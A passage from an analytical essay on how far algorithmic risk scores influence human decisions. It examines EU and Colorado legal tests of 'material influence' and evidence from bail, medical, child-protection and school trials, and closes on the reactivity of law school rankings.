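In February 2025, the court returned to the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Disclosing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information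 is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. SCHUFA gave OQ a general description and appealed to secrecy, which would probably not meet this standard.

This kind of explanation covers the score, which is only part of what the customer wants to know. The agency can say how much one fewer missed payment would have raised the score, but only the phone company can say whether that would have been enough for a contract.

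The other case concerned a system that the Austrian public employment service had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as their age, sex, education and employment history. The system sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances, which could affect the support they received. Advisers had the final say. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but a federal administrative court lifted the ban later that year. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. The Supreme Administrative Court held that the estimate could be a decision if it largely determined what advisers did, even though they could formally depart from it.

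So the SCHUFA reasoning applies within a single organisation as well as between an agency and its customers. It also requires courts to determine why an official agrees with a score, which is difficult. In the Austrian case, an official who always agrees with the estimate might be deferring to it, or might be an experienced adviser who sees the same obstacles to employment.

### Colorado's definition of material influence

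The Colorado General Assembly defines "materially influence" to mean that an output is a "non-de minimis", or more than trivial, factor in a decision and affects the outcome. This is a lower threshold than "a determining role", and the law does not require the decision to be fully automated.

An example shows why there might be two parts. Suppose a loan officer gives points for everything that counts against an applicant and refuses the loan if the total reaches 20. One applicant gets 25 points from her file and 10 from a high risk score. The score is a substantial factor in the officer's thinking, but the officer would have refused her without it. Another applicant gets 18 points from his file and 3 from the score. The score supplies only a seventh of his total, but without it he would have got the loan.

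On a strict reading, the score did not affect the first applicant's outcome. But the legislature added that an output can affect the outcome by "scoring", "ranking" or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a Consequential Decision is made". An output could arguably alter how an officer makes a decision without altering the result, so the definition leaves some doubt about whether anyone has to show that the applicant would have been treated differently without the score.

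If a covered output materially influenced a refusal, the company must describe the decision and the technology's role in it within thirty days. The applicant can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The right to correction doesn't cover scores and predictions, so she can use it to fix a wrongly recorded missed payment but not to change her score directly.

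The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two ways to apply the definition. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it doesn't become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, and it may be so if independent information played a significantly larger role. For the applicant with 18 points from his file and 3 from the score, the score is plainly material under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, a bank could argue that the score was de minimis because the file counted for six times as much, even though he lost the loan because of the score.

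According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice between the standards would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

Under both standards, the department would presume material influence if an output such as a score, prediction or ranking concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision (or it was used to screen what the decision-maker saw), and the output was consistent with the outcome. Both also defined "other inference" as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", which would presumably include a sentence calling a job applicant "a capable administrator with little leadership experience".

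### Ninety agreements and no influence

The presumption's weakness is that agreement with a score is poor evidence of the score's influence. Suppose two loan officers each decide the same 100 applications, of which 25 score above the bank's 20% threshold and 75 score below it. An officer agrees with the score when she refuses someone above the threshold or lends to someone below it.

The first officer reads each file and decides before she looks at the score, and the score never changes her decision. She refuses 20 of the 25 high-risk applicants and 5 of the other 75, so her decisions match the score in 20 + 70 = 90 of the 100 cases.

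The second officer is less confident. Working alone, she would have refused 10 of the high-risk applicants and 15 of the low-risk ones, agreeing with the score in 70 cases (10 refusals and 60 acceptances). After seeing the scores, she refuses 10 high-risk applicants she would have accepted and accepts 10 low-risk applicants she would have refused.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
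| Agreement with the score if she had not seen it | 90 | 70 |
| Agreement after seeing it | 90 | 90 |
| Refusals without the score | 25 | 25 |
| Refusals with the score | 25 | 25 |
| Decisions the score changed | 0 | 20 |

The bank's final records can be identical for the two officers, including the names of the people they refused. The officers have the same rate of agreement with the score and the same number of refusals, so the bank can't tell from either figure that the second officer changed a fifth of her decisions. It would need to know what each officer would have done without the score.

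A high rate of agreement is also expected when the officer and the model use the same evidence. If the first officer's refusals were unrelated to the score, she would have agreed with it in about 62 or 63 cases by chance. She agrees in 90 because her decisions and the score both depend on missed payments.

A score can still influence an officer who decides against it. Suppose she is about to refuse an applicant with a thin credit file when she notices an unexpectedly high risk score. She phones the applicant, learns that the missed payments were a bank's error, and approves the loan. The score changed the outcome by making her investigate, but the August presumption would not have applied because the score pointed towards refusal.

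### The Chamber's objection and the case for a presumption

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made the statistical objection twice. In September, its senior vice president Jordan Crenshaw supported Standard 2 and warned that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that a decision-maker reviewed and happened to agree with (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*). The department chose Standard 2 for its October draft but kept the presumption for reviewed outputs that are consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026) responded that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" and penalises accuracy. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the right answer will often agree with an accurate tool, so the presumption applies more often as tools become more accurate.

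This is statistically correct, and the first officer is an example. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. A refused applicant can't see what the officer read or in what order, whereas the bank can record both. If refused applicants had to prove that the score influenced the decision, they would usually lose, including the 10 whom the second officer would have accepted without the score.

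Consumer groups made a similar point before the drafts appeared. In July comments to the department, EPIC (a privacy research and advocacy centre), Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay (2026) supported the legislature's definition of material influence and asked for a broad reading of "consequential decision". They argued that without specific disclosures, consumers would have to prove both that a company had used the technology and how it had affected the decision. They also insisted that a human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a company. In October, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but objected to provisions that companies could use to evade responsibility.

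The fairness of the presumption depends largely on what evidence can rebut it. The best evidence in the Colorado Department of Law's August notice appeared under Standard 1, where a company could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before the output became available. With that record, the company could rebut the presumption in all 90 cases where the first officer agreed with the score. For the second officer, it could do so in 70 cases and identify the 20 decisions she changed. An officer who knows a score is coming may read the file less carefully the first time, but the record still provides evidence about the right comparison, which is between the officer's decisions with and without the score.

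Standard 1 also accepted proof that the decision followed from another documented and consistently applied rule, such as the department's example of a minimum grade average. If a bank refuses everyone with an unpaid court judgment, an applicant with such a judgment is refused whatever their score.

Evidence under Standard 2 mostly concerned the quality of the human review. A company could show that the decision-maker had analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood the subject and had the authority to decide for herself. The second officer could meet all these conditions even though the score changed 20 of her decisions. She read the files and was free to disagree, and the file in a borderline case contains support for either result.

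The Chamber correctly identified a confusion between correlation and causation, but its proposed test doesn't measure causation either. Crenshaw asked the department to remove the condition about agreement with the outcome and to rely instead on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. These are good safeguards against rubber-stamping, but they show only that the reviewer could have departed from the score, not that she would have made the same decision without it.

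### The final rules

Colorado's attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). Matt Staney, who writes about recruitment, describes a presumption that applies when an output such as a score or ranking concerns a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. He doesn't mention agreement with the outcome as a condition.

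If the attorney general did drop that condition, the presumption now covers all 100 of each officer's decisions, including the 10 in which she went against the score. As the Chamber wanted, the rule would no longer infer influence from agreement with the score, but it would instead presume influence whenever someone has seen the output. That would at least cover the officer who approved a loan because a bad score made her investigate. Staney says employers will need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree, and he doubts that many hiring teams have recorded this.

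### Decisions with several stages

Both approaches work best when one output reaches one decision-maker. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), published before the SCHUFA judgment, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined profiling that happens in several stages, some automated and some human. They argued that courts would struggle to apply Article 22 clearly and consistently to such systems.

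One of their concerns is that an early automated stage can close off outcomes before any person is involved. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software scores them all and passes the top 100 to a recruiter, who reads those applications carefully and hires five people. Someone who inspected only the final stage would miss the 900 applicants who were rejected on their scores alone, without any human review. Colorado's August draft dealt with such cases by extending the presumption to outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees.

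Binns and Veale also asked whether a stage is significant because of the effects it could have or only because of those it does have. A bank might automatically approve everyone with a good score and send the rest to an officer. The same calculation then decides some applications but only starts a review of others, and the bank doesn't know which applications it will decide until it runs the calculation.

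The SCHUFA test is also hard to apply to combined scores. A bank might buy default estimates from three agencies and refuse any applicant whose average is above 20%. One agency's estimate of 25% leads to a refusal if the others give 22% and 24%, but not if they give 10% and 12%. Perhaps no single agency's score leads to refusal in almost all cases, even though the three together settle every application. Because the bank's own decision would be automated, the applicant could ask the bank to explain it. But the bank may not know how the agencies reached their estimates, which is the gap the Court of Justice set out to close.

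Another approach is to regulate uses and their impacts instead of particular techniques or stages. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay proposed a partial version of this for Colorado. They wanted the state to cover uses with the "potential to meaningfully impact" someone's safety or well-being, and uses that can affect access to important services. They also wanted it to cover a general chatbot such as ChatGPT whenever somebody uses it to produce a score for a decision, even though it doesn't normally produce scores.

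A test of potential impact has a practical advantage over both SCHUFA and Colorado's definition, because a company can apply it before anyone has relied on the output. It would cover the recruiter's software and the three credit agencies without anyone having to work out which stage was decisive. But it could cover too much, since almost any information useful to a lender could change a loan decision. A workable version would need a list of important decisions, as the EU and Colorado already have, and duties light enough to impose on companies whose scores turn out to change nothing. One such duty could be explaining how a score was calculated. Banning the score, or requiring a second human review of every case, would still need evidence of what people do when they see the score.

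## Do officials and doctors decide differently when shown a score?

Officials and doctors usually decide at least some cases differently when shown a score. Researchers have studied judges, cancer doctors, teachers and child protection workers who received a score about the person they were dealing with. In several of these studies, the overall rate of bail or investigation hardly changed, but it applied to different people. In others, researchers detected no effect. Most of the scores came from points systems or simple regressions, which can't respond to a reader's objections as a chatbot can.

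### Withholding the score at random

Colorado presumes influence in some cases because nobody can observe what a decision-maker would have done without the score. A randomised trial partly solves this problem. A computer scores every case, and a random draw determines whether the decision-maker sees the score. Since only chance separates the two groups, they should be alike on average in everything else, including facts nobody recorded. If the decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, showing the score caused the difference.

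*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses *D*(1) for the decision in a case if the judge sees the output and *D*(0) for the decision if the judge doesn't. Researchers can observe only one of the two in each case. But they can estimate the average effect of showing the output, compared with showing no output, by taking the average of *D*(1) over the cases where the judge saw it and subtracting the average of *D*(0) over the cases where the judge didn't.

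Other comparisons are weaker. If a county's decisions change after it buys a tool, the cause may be a change in the law or in the mix of cases. Officials who consult a tool may decide differently from colleagues who don't because of other differences between the two groups. The rate of agreement with a score is also weak evidence because, as the two loan officers illustrated, people often agree with a score they have never seen.

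### A bail trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured that last kind of agreement directly. At a first hearing there, the judge can release an arrested person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula combines these scores with local priorities to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even.

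In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and 705 of the 948 with it, about 75% each time. The printout looks almost perfectly decision-neutral on this measure, but less so when the cases are divided by the formula's recommendation, using the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' slightly updated version of the data.

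| Formula's recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

With the printout, the judge demanded cash less often where the formula recommended a signature bond and more often where it recommended cash, so the overall share of cash decisions barely changed. The judge agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. An audit of only the cases with a printout could overstate the judge's reliance on it, because most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

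The printout didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate; the rate of mistakes was about the same with and without it. Mistakes are hard to measure because nobody knows whether a person who had to post cash bail would have offended after release on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues start from the fact that the number of people who faced cash bail needlessly equals the number who would have behaved well on a signature bond, minus the number who got one and behaved well. The first quantity is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same on average in the groups with and without the printout, so it cancels out when one compares them.

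The trial is a limited test of how descriptive scores affect decisions. It covered a single judge, and the printout contained a recommendation as well as scores, so the 5.6 points can't be attributed to the scores alone. The judge also saw printouts in about half of all cases and may have learned to predict what the others would have contained. If so, the comparison understates the difference between a court that uses the PSA and one with no exposure to it.

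### Kentucky before and after the recommendations

Kentucky offers a way to separate the effect of a score from that of a recommendation, because its judges already had a risk score when a new policy added recommendations based on it in June 2011. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, 0 to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The policy recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges therefore received a lenient recommendation for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14, even though the two were almost identical on paper.

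Other things, including the label, also changed between 13 and 14 points, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured how much the gap between the two sides grew after the policy began. Lenient decisions rose by around 40% for cases just below the line. Some of this rise could have come from judges who had ignored the score until the policy required them to consider it. To correct for this, Albright used the line between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The jump in decisions there, before and after the policy, suggests that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After this correction, recommendations alone increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

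The evidence therefore gives some support to lawmakers who treat recommendations as more influential than descriptions. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can say the state advised it, which a score alone doesn't allow. But the correction works only because judges also responded to the labels. Two defendants with the same recommendation and scores one point apart could expect different treatment because one was labeled "low" risk and the other "moderate".

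Other evidence from Kentucky suggests a smaller effect. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined Kentucky's bail reform and Virginia's sentencing reform in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society. The risk assessment tools in both states recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, yet incarceration rates changed little or not at all. However, The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released in Kentucky without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory.

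These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A defendant who would have paid $500 and gone home now goes home without paying, which changes the judge's decision but not the jail population. A company could describe the same tool as highly influential or as having no effect, depending on which outcome it reported.

### How much weight to give to risk

A score can change a decision by changing either the decision-maker's estimate of the risk or how much risk they will accept. Suppose a loan officer refuses anyone she thinks has more than a 20% risk of default, and she puts an applicant at 15%. If she sees a score of 25%, she might raise her estimate above 20% and refuse. If the score is also 15%, her estimate stays the same, but seeing a number might make her more anxious about defaults in general, so she starts refusing people above 12%. The applicant loses the loan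 either way, so an ordinary trial can't show which change occurred.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an online experiment to separate a risk assessment's effect on people's estimates of risk from its effect on how they act on those estimates. In the experiment, 2,140 members of the American public made simulated decisions about holding defendants before trial or granting government loans for home improvements. Green and Chen estimated how likely participants were to detain a defendant or refuse a loan at each level of perceived risk, with and without a risk assessment. If an assessment only improves people's estimates, that relationship should be the same in both cases.

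Seeing a risk assessment changed how participants weighed risk in both settings. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loans task, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3% less aid. Their predictions also became more accurate.

This is a cleaner test of description than the Wisconsin trial, but the participants weren't officials and their decisions didn't send anyone to jail. Green and Chen reply that in other research, judges and financial professionals have shown many of the same biases as laypeople. The effect could therefore plausibly occur in real courts, though we don't know how large it would be there. How much risk a government should accept to keep people out of jail or help poor homeowners is a policy question. If the effect does carry over, an agency could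 shift the answer by installing a tool whose output includes no recommendation on that question.

### Mortality estimates and text messages

Hospitals rarely present a prediction on its own. Manz, Parikh and colleagues studied nine cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania in 2019 (*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, 2020). They wanted oncologists to hold more "serious illness conversations" with patients about their prognosis and what they want from treatment. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days.

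In this stepped-wedge trial, all the clinics began with usual care, and a few switched to the new system every four weeks, in random order, until all had switched. The researchers could compare clinics that had switched with those still waiting, while allowing for changes that affected everyone. The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Among high-risk patients, the share of visits that led to a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%, an adjusted increase of 11.6 percentage points.

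Clinicians received a weekly email that compared their number of conversations with their colleagues' and linked to a list of up to six high-risk patients "who may benefit" from a conversation. Unless they had opted out, they also received a text message on the morning of each listed patient's visit, reminding them to consider having one. Manz and colleagues say the list included patients' identities and any earlier conversations, but they don't mention a percentage, so many clinicians may have seen who was on the list without seeing a risk estimate. The result therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of a mortality estimate.

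A later trial, reported in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), kept the text reminders for all 4,450 patients and randomly assigned some clinical teams to also receive comparisons with colleagues. Clinicians had conversations with 11.2% of patients when neither the comparisons nor a patient questionnaire was added, and with 11.5% when only the comparisons were added. The comparisons therefore probably contributed little to the original result, though clinicians in the first trial had already been getting a version of them during the control period.

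That leaves the list and the text reminders, and neither trial gave clinicians one without the other. Manz and colleagues suspect that the reminders, which were sent by default, may have mattered most. However, conversations also increased by nearly 2 points among patients whom the model had not flagged and about whom clinicians received no text, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about mortality. To separate the two effects, a hospital would have to give some clinicians the estimates without reminders and others reminders about all their patients without estimates.

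The combined system affected treatment as well as conversations. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, a follow-up with 20,506 patients, found that the use of systemic cancer treatment near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. A mortality estimate that changes treatment could in principle help make itself come true. The more immediate issue is how to classify such software, because the model only ranks patients and the instruction to act comes in a text message that a different supplier could easily send.

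### Child protection workers and wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has summarised the family's records in a score from 1 to 20. The riskiest cases also carry a "mandatory" label, and a worker who wants to close one needs a supervisor's approval.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared about 19 months before the launch with about 17 months after it. The county investigated around 45% of reports in both periods, presumably because it had the staff for about that many. But among reports whose records qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

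It later emerged that a fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers had seen some incorrect scores. This allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to check whether staff followed the displayed scores, and they found that staff often didn't. Among reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports marked on screen as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked in error.

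De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can catch a machine's mistakes. They add that these workers still had the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed, which may not be true of their successors. But the workers may have ignored the score and still investigated more of the underestimated cases, because the calls and records were more alarming. Consistent with that, among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the investigation rate was roughly the same however low the displayed score was. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that the tool did influence them, but that is a before-and-after comparison. Overall, the evidence suggests that workers relied partly on the score, but gives little indication of how much.

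### Newer trials in child protection

Several counties have since allowed stronger tests. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. The tool did not recommend a decision, and almost all the data behind the score was already in records the teams could look up, so the score was about as close to a pure description as a working agency is likely to use.

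Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated about the same share of families as before and no more of the children with high scores, so an audit would have found no sign that they deferred to the score. Yet hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, and a broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The teams had shifted their investigations toward children who were in more danger for reasons the score didn't capture.

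Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes, which suggest that teams with access to the score spent more of their discussion on family structure and recent changes in the child's circumstances. Perhaps the score saved them from having to piece together the family's history. This explanation is less certain than the trial itself, and a *p*-value of 0.046 isn't overwhelming evidence, but it describes a kind of influence that no rule based on agreement would detect.

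Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where a separate trial gave some teams access to a similar tool. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, often by saying it relied too much on the past. The researchers found only two decisions that staff changed in response to a high score.

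Two is a small number, but a transcript shows a score's influence only when someone takes a position and then abandons it. If the score shapes the discussion from the start, as the other Colorado trial suggests, the transcript may contain no such change. It is also quite possible that the Douglas County teams mostly ignored the score.

Two other recent studies found effects at opposite ends of the risk scale. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment also fell. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a western county where, because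 of a technical limitation, staff could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score made staff slightly less likely to investigate low-risk reports but had no effect on higher-risk ones. The effect on low-risk reports faded over time.

The tools in these counties are similar, so the difference probably comes from the agencies. Northampton's supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, while the western county's teams were deciding which reports to take up at all. A supplier that tests its score in one office doesn't learn much about how people in another will rely on it.

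### An accurate warning with no detectable effect

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is the best-documented case of an accurate score that may have changed nothing. From 2012 to 2023, the state used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to predict who would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) examined nearly a decade of these predictions, covering over 200,000 students. About 97% of the students the system rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high risk.

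To estimate the system's effect, they compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs between risk categories. These pupils had almost the same predicted risk but different labels, so a gap in graduation between them would suggest that the label mattered. A higher-risk label appeared to increase graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. Restricting the comparison to schools that actively used the system didn't make the result clearer.

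This null result is too imprecise to rule out a 10% improvement. The method also compares pupils on either side of the line between two labels, not pupils with and without the system. If schools had used the scores to help everyone in the middle of the range, pupils on both sides would have benefited equally and the method would have found no difference.

Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were not much more encouraging. The US Department of Education ran one in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. According to Perdomo and colleagues, after a year it found a small reduction in chronic absence and no effect on suspensions or low grades. Another trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

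Two of the possible explanations for the Wisconsin result have different implications for neutrality. Perhaps staff didn't act on the warnings. About two-thirds of schools regularly logged in, but that doesn't show that they used what they saw. The state suggested that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score. Or staff may have acted, but the extra tutoring or phone calls home didn't help. In that case the score changed decisions without changing graduation. According to the same paper, nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response, so the data can't be used to tell which of these two explanations is right.

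The third explanation is that schools learned little that mattered from the individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues show that facts about schools and districts alone, such as size, budget and average income, are enough to choose an equally suitable group of pupils for help. Five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts. Like the lender whose own records already sorted its applicants, a principal at one of those schools had little need for software to know that many pupils were at risk.

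A warning might also affect more than graduation. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk. She objected that by listing children this way, "you're already labeling them". A teacher who expects less of a pupil has changed how she treats that pupil, even if the pupil graduates on time.

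### What an average of zero can hide

An average effect of zero can come from a score that nobody uses, or from one that pushes different decisions in different directions. In Dane County, splitting the cases by recommendation showed one pair of opposing shifts, and there may have been another by gender. In Imai and colleagues' figures, signature bonds rose from 79% to 84% of cases for women and fell from 74% to 72% for men. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because only about 400 of the arrested people were women.

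Averages also combine people who use a score well with people who use it badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The rest did at least as well, so requiring every judge to defer would improve most judges' decisions but might worsen those of a minority. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools.

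A score can affect how a decision is justified without changing the decision itself. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. A judge who has already decided to be strict may cite a high score and omit a low one. If so, an experiment that withheld the scores would correctly show no effect on outcomes. The defendant would still face a decision that looked more scientific than it was and might be harder to contest.

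Even a perfectly run trial cannot show exactly how many decisions a score changed. Among the Dane County cases where the formula recommended cash, the judge demanded it 43.3% of the time without the printout and 51.6% with it. The printout could have changed as few as 8.3% of these decisions, if every change was toward cash, or as many as 94.9%, if it reversed all of the 43.3% and led the judge to demand cash in an entirely different 51.6%. For cases where the formula recommended a signature, the range is 3.4% to 26.3%. If we weight the two groups by size and ignore sampling error, the printout changed between 5% and 51% of all decisions.

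The top of that range is absurd as a description of a real judge, but randomisation can't rule it out. Randomisation also can't identify the defendants whose bail depended on the score, who are the people a test of material influence is meant to protect. Identifying them would require judges to record a judgement before seeing the score, and Colorado's August notice accepted such records as evidence.

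## How do published scores change what they measure?

The scores in those trials went to officials, and the people scored mostly had no chance to respond. When an organisation publishes scores, the people and institutions scored can see them and respond, which may change what the scores measure. Sociologists use the term reactivity for changes in people or institutions that result from being measured, scored or ranked. The best-known study of reactivity concerns American law schools, which U.S. News & World Report has ranked every year since 1990.

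### What law schools did about their rank

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder identified two mechanisms through which rankings change schools. They interviewed deans, other administrators, professors and students for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), which draws on more than 200 interviews.

A published score can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a law school drops from 30th to 36th because of a tiny difference in its overall score. Some strong applicants go elsewhere because of the drop, so the next class has lower test scores, and the following year the school deserves its 36th place. Reputation scores can work similarly. U.S. News asks law professors to rate nearly 200 schools, most of which they hardly know, so a professor may base her ratings partly on last year's ranking.

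The other mechanism is commensuration, turning different qualities into amounts of a single thing. A school that trains public defenders for a rural state differs in kind from one that sends its graduates to New York law firms. A ranking turns this difference into a gap of perhaps 80 places. Qualities that aren't in the formula can't improve a school's rank, however much its students value them.

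The interviewees described changes throughout their schools. Because the formula counted the median test score, admissions offices gave more weight to scores and moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students who would raise the median. Schools paid for glossy brochures to impress the professors who filled in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, which left less time for advising students. Some schools also gamed the figures by putting applicants with low scores into part-time programmes that the formula left out, or by giving unemployed graduates temporary jobs to count them as employed.

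Interviews like these are good evidence of motive. If a dean says she turned down an applicant to protect the median, the ranking probably did influence that decision. But interviews can't measure how large the effect was across all schools. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?*, estimated it statistically and found that a school's rank affected both applicants' choices and the school's own admissions decisions. This supports the first half of the prophecy, that rank influences applicants, although a regression can't rule out every other factor that might affect both. The full loop, in which a random drop in rank eventually makes a school worse, is mostly inferred from the separate steps.

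### The boycott of 2022 and 2023

Yale Law School, which U.S. News had consistently ranked first, announced in November 2022 that it would stop cooperating. Harvard followed within hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Rejecting the Rankings*. By the time New York University left, 11 of the top 14 schools had withdrawn, as Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger* counted them, while Chicago and Cornell stayed. Yale's dean said the rankings discouraged support for public interest careers and for students who needed financial aid. Her school also objected to the reliance on grades and test scores, according to the ABA Journal's *Which law schools are now boycotting US News rankings?*

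U.S. News still ranked the schools that boycotted it, mostly using data their accreditor required them to publish, and it changed its formula. In *The Politics of Prestige*, Conklin (2025) calls the cuts to the weights of grades, test scores and peer reputation drastic. The combined weight of grades and test scores fell from 20% to 9%, and the weight of peer reputation fell from 25% to 12.5%, while the weight of graduates' employment rose from 14% to 33%.

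A change in weights can reverse the order of two schools even if neither school has changed. Suppose one scores 10 points higher on employment, the other scores 10 points higher on peer reputation, and they are otherwise equal. The school with the better reputation leads by 2.5 − 1.4 = 1.1 points under the old weights, but the school with the better employment score leads by 3.3 − 1.25 = 2.05 points under the new ones.

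U.S. News also discarded the reputation ratings that boycotting schools had submitted. The law professor Derek Muller, whose figures appeared on TaxProf Blog, found that peer scores at about 60 such schools then fell by an average of 0.043 on a five-point scale, less than half the 0.1 he had predicted. Scores fell at 28 schools and rose at 7. A drop that small could have several causes, so it is weak evidence that boycotting the rankings hurt schools' reputations.

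The new formula may have had a larger effect on budgets. The old one counted spending per student, so a dean could tell her university that more money would raise the law school's rank. In a later post on TaxProf Blog, Muller suggested that law schools may have lost one of their best bargaining chips by getting the spending measures removed. If he is right, the old ranking had been influencing university budgets for years, though he argues from incentives and doesn't show how much budgets changed.

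Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, argued that the old rankings had given applicants useful, broad guidance about tiers of prestige. TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) relayed the site's complaint that the boycott and the changes made in response had ruined this. The complaint has some force, since an applicant without lawyers in the family has few other ways to learn which degrees impress employers. But Above the Law also described the top 14 as schools "which we all decided would be better" than the next tier. If employers prefer those schools partly because of decades of rankings, departing from the old order doesn't by itself make the new list wrong, because the old list helped to create that order.

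### Do rankings only report what people already knew?

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still doubt that rankings have much effect. Yale attracts better applicants than a school ranked 100th, and presumably would even if U.S. News had never existed. Rank and applications could be correlated simply because both reflect the school's quality.

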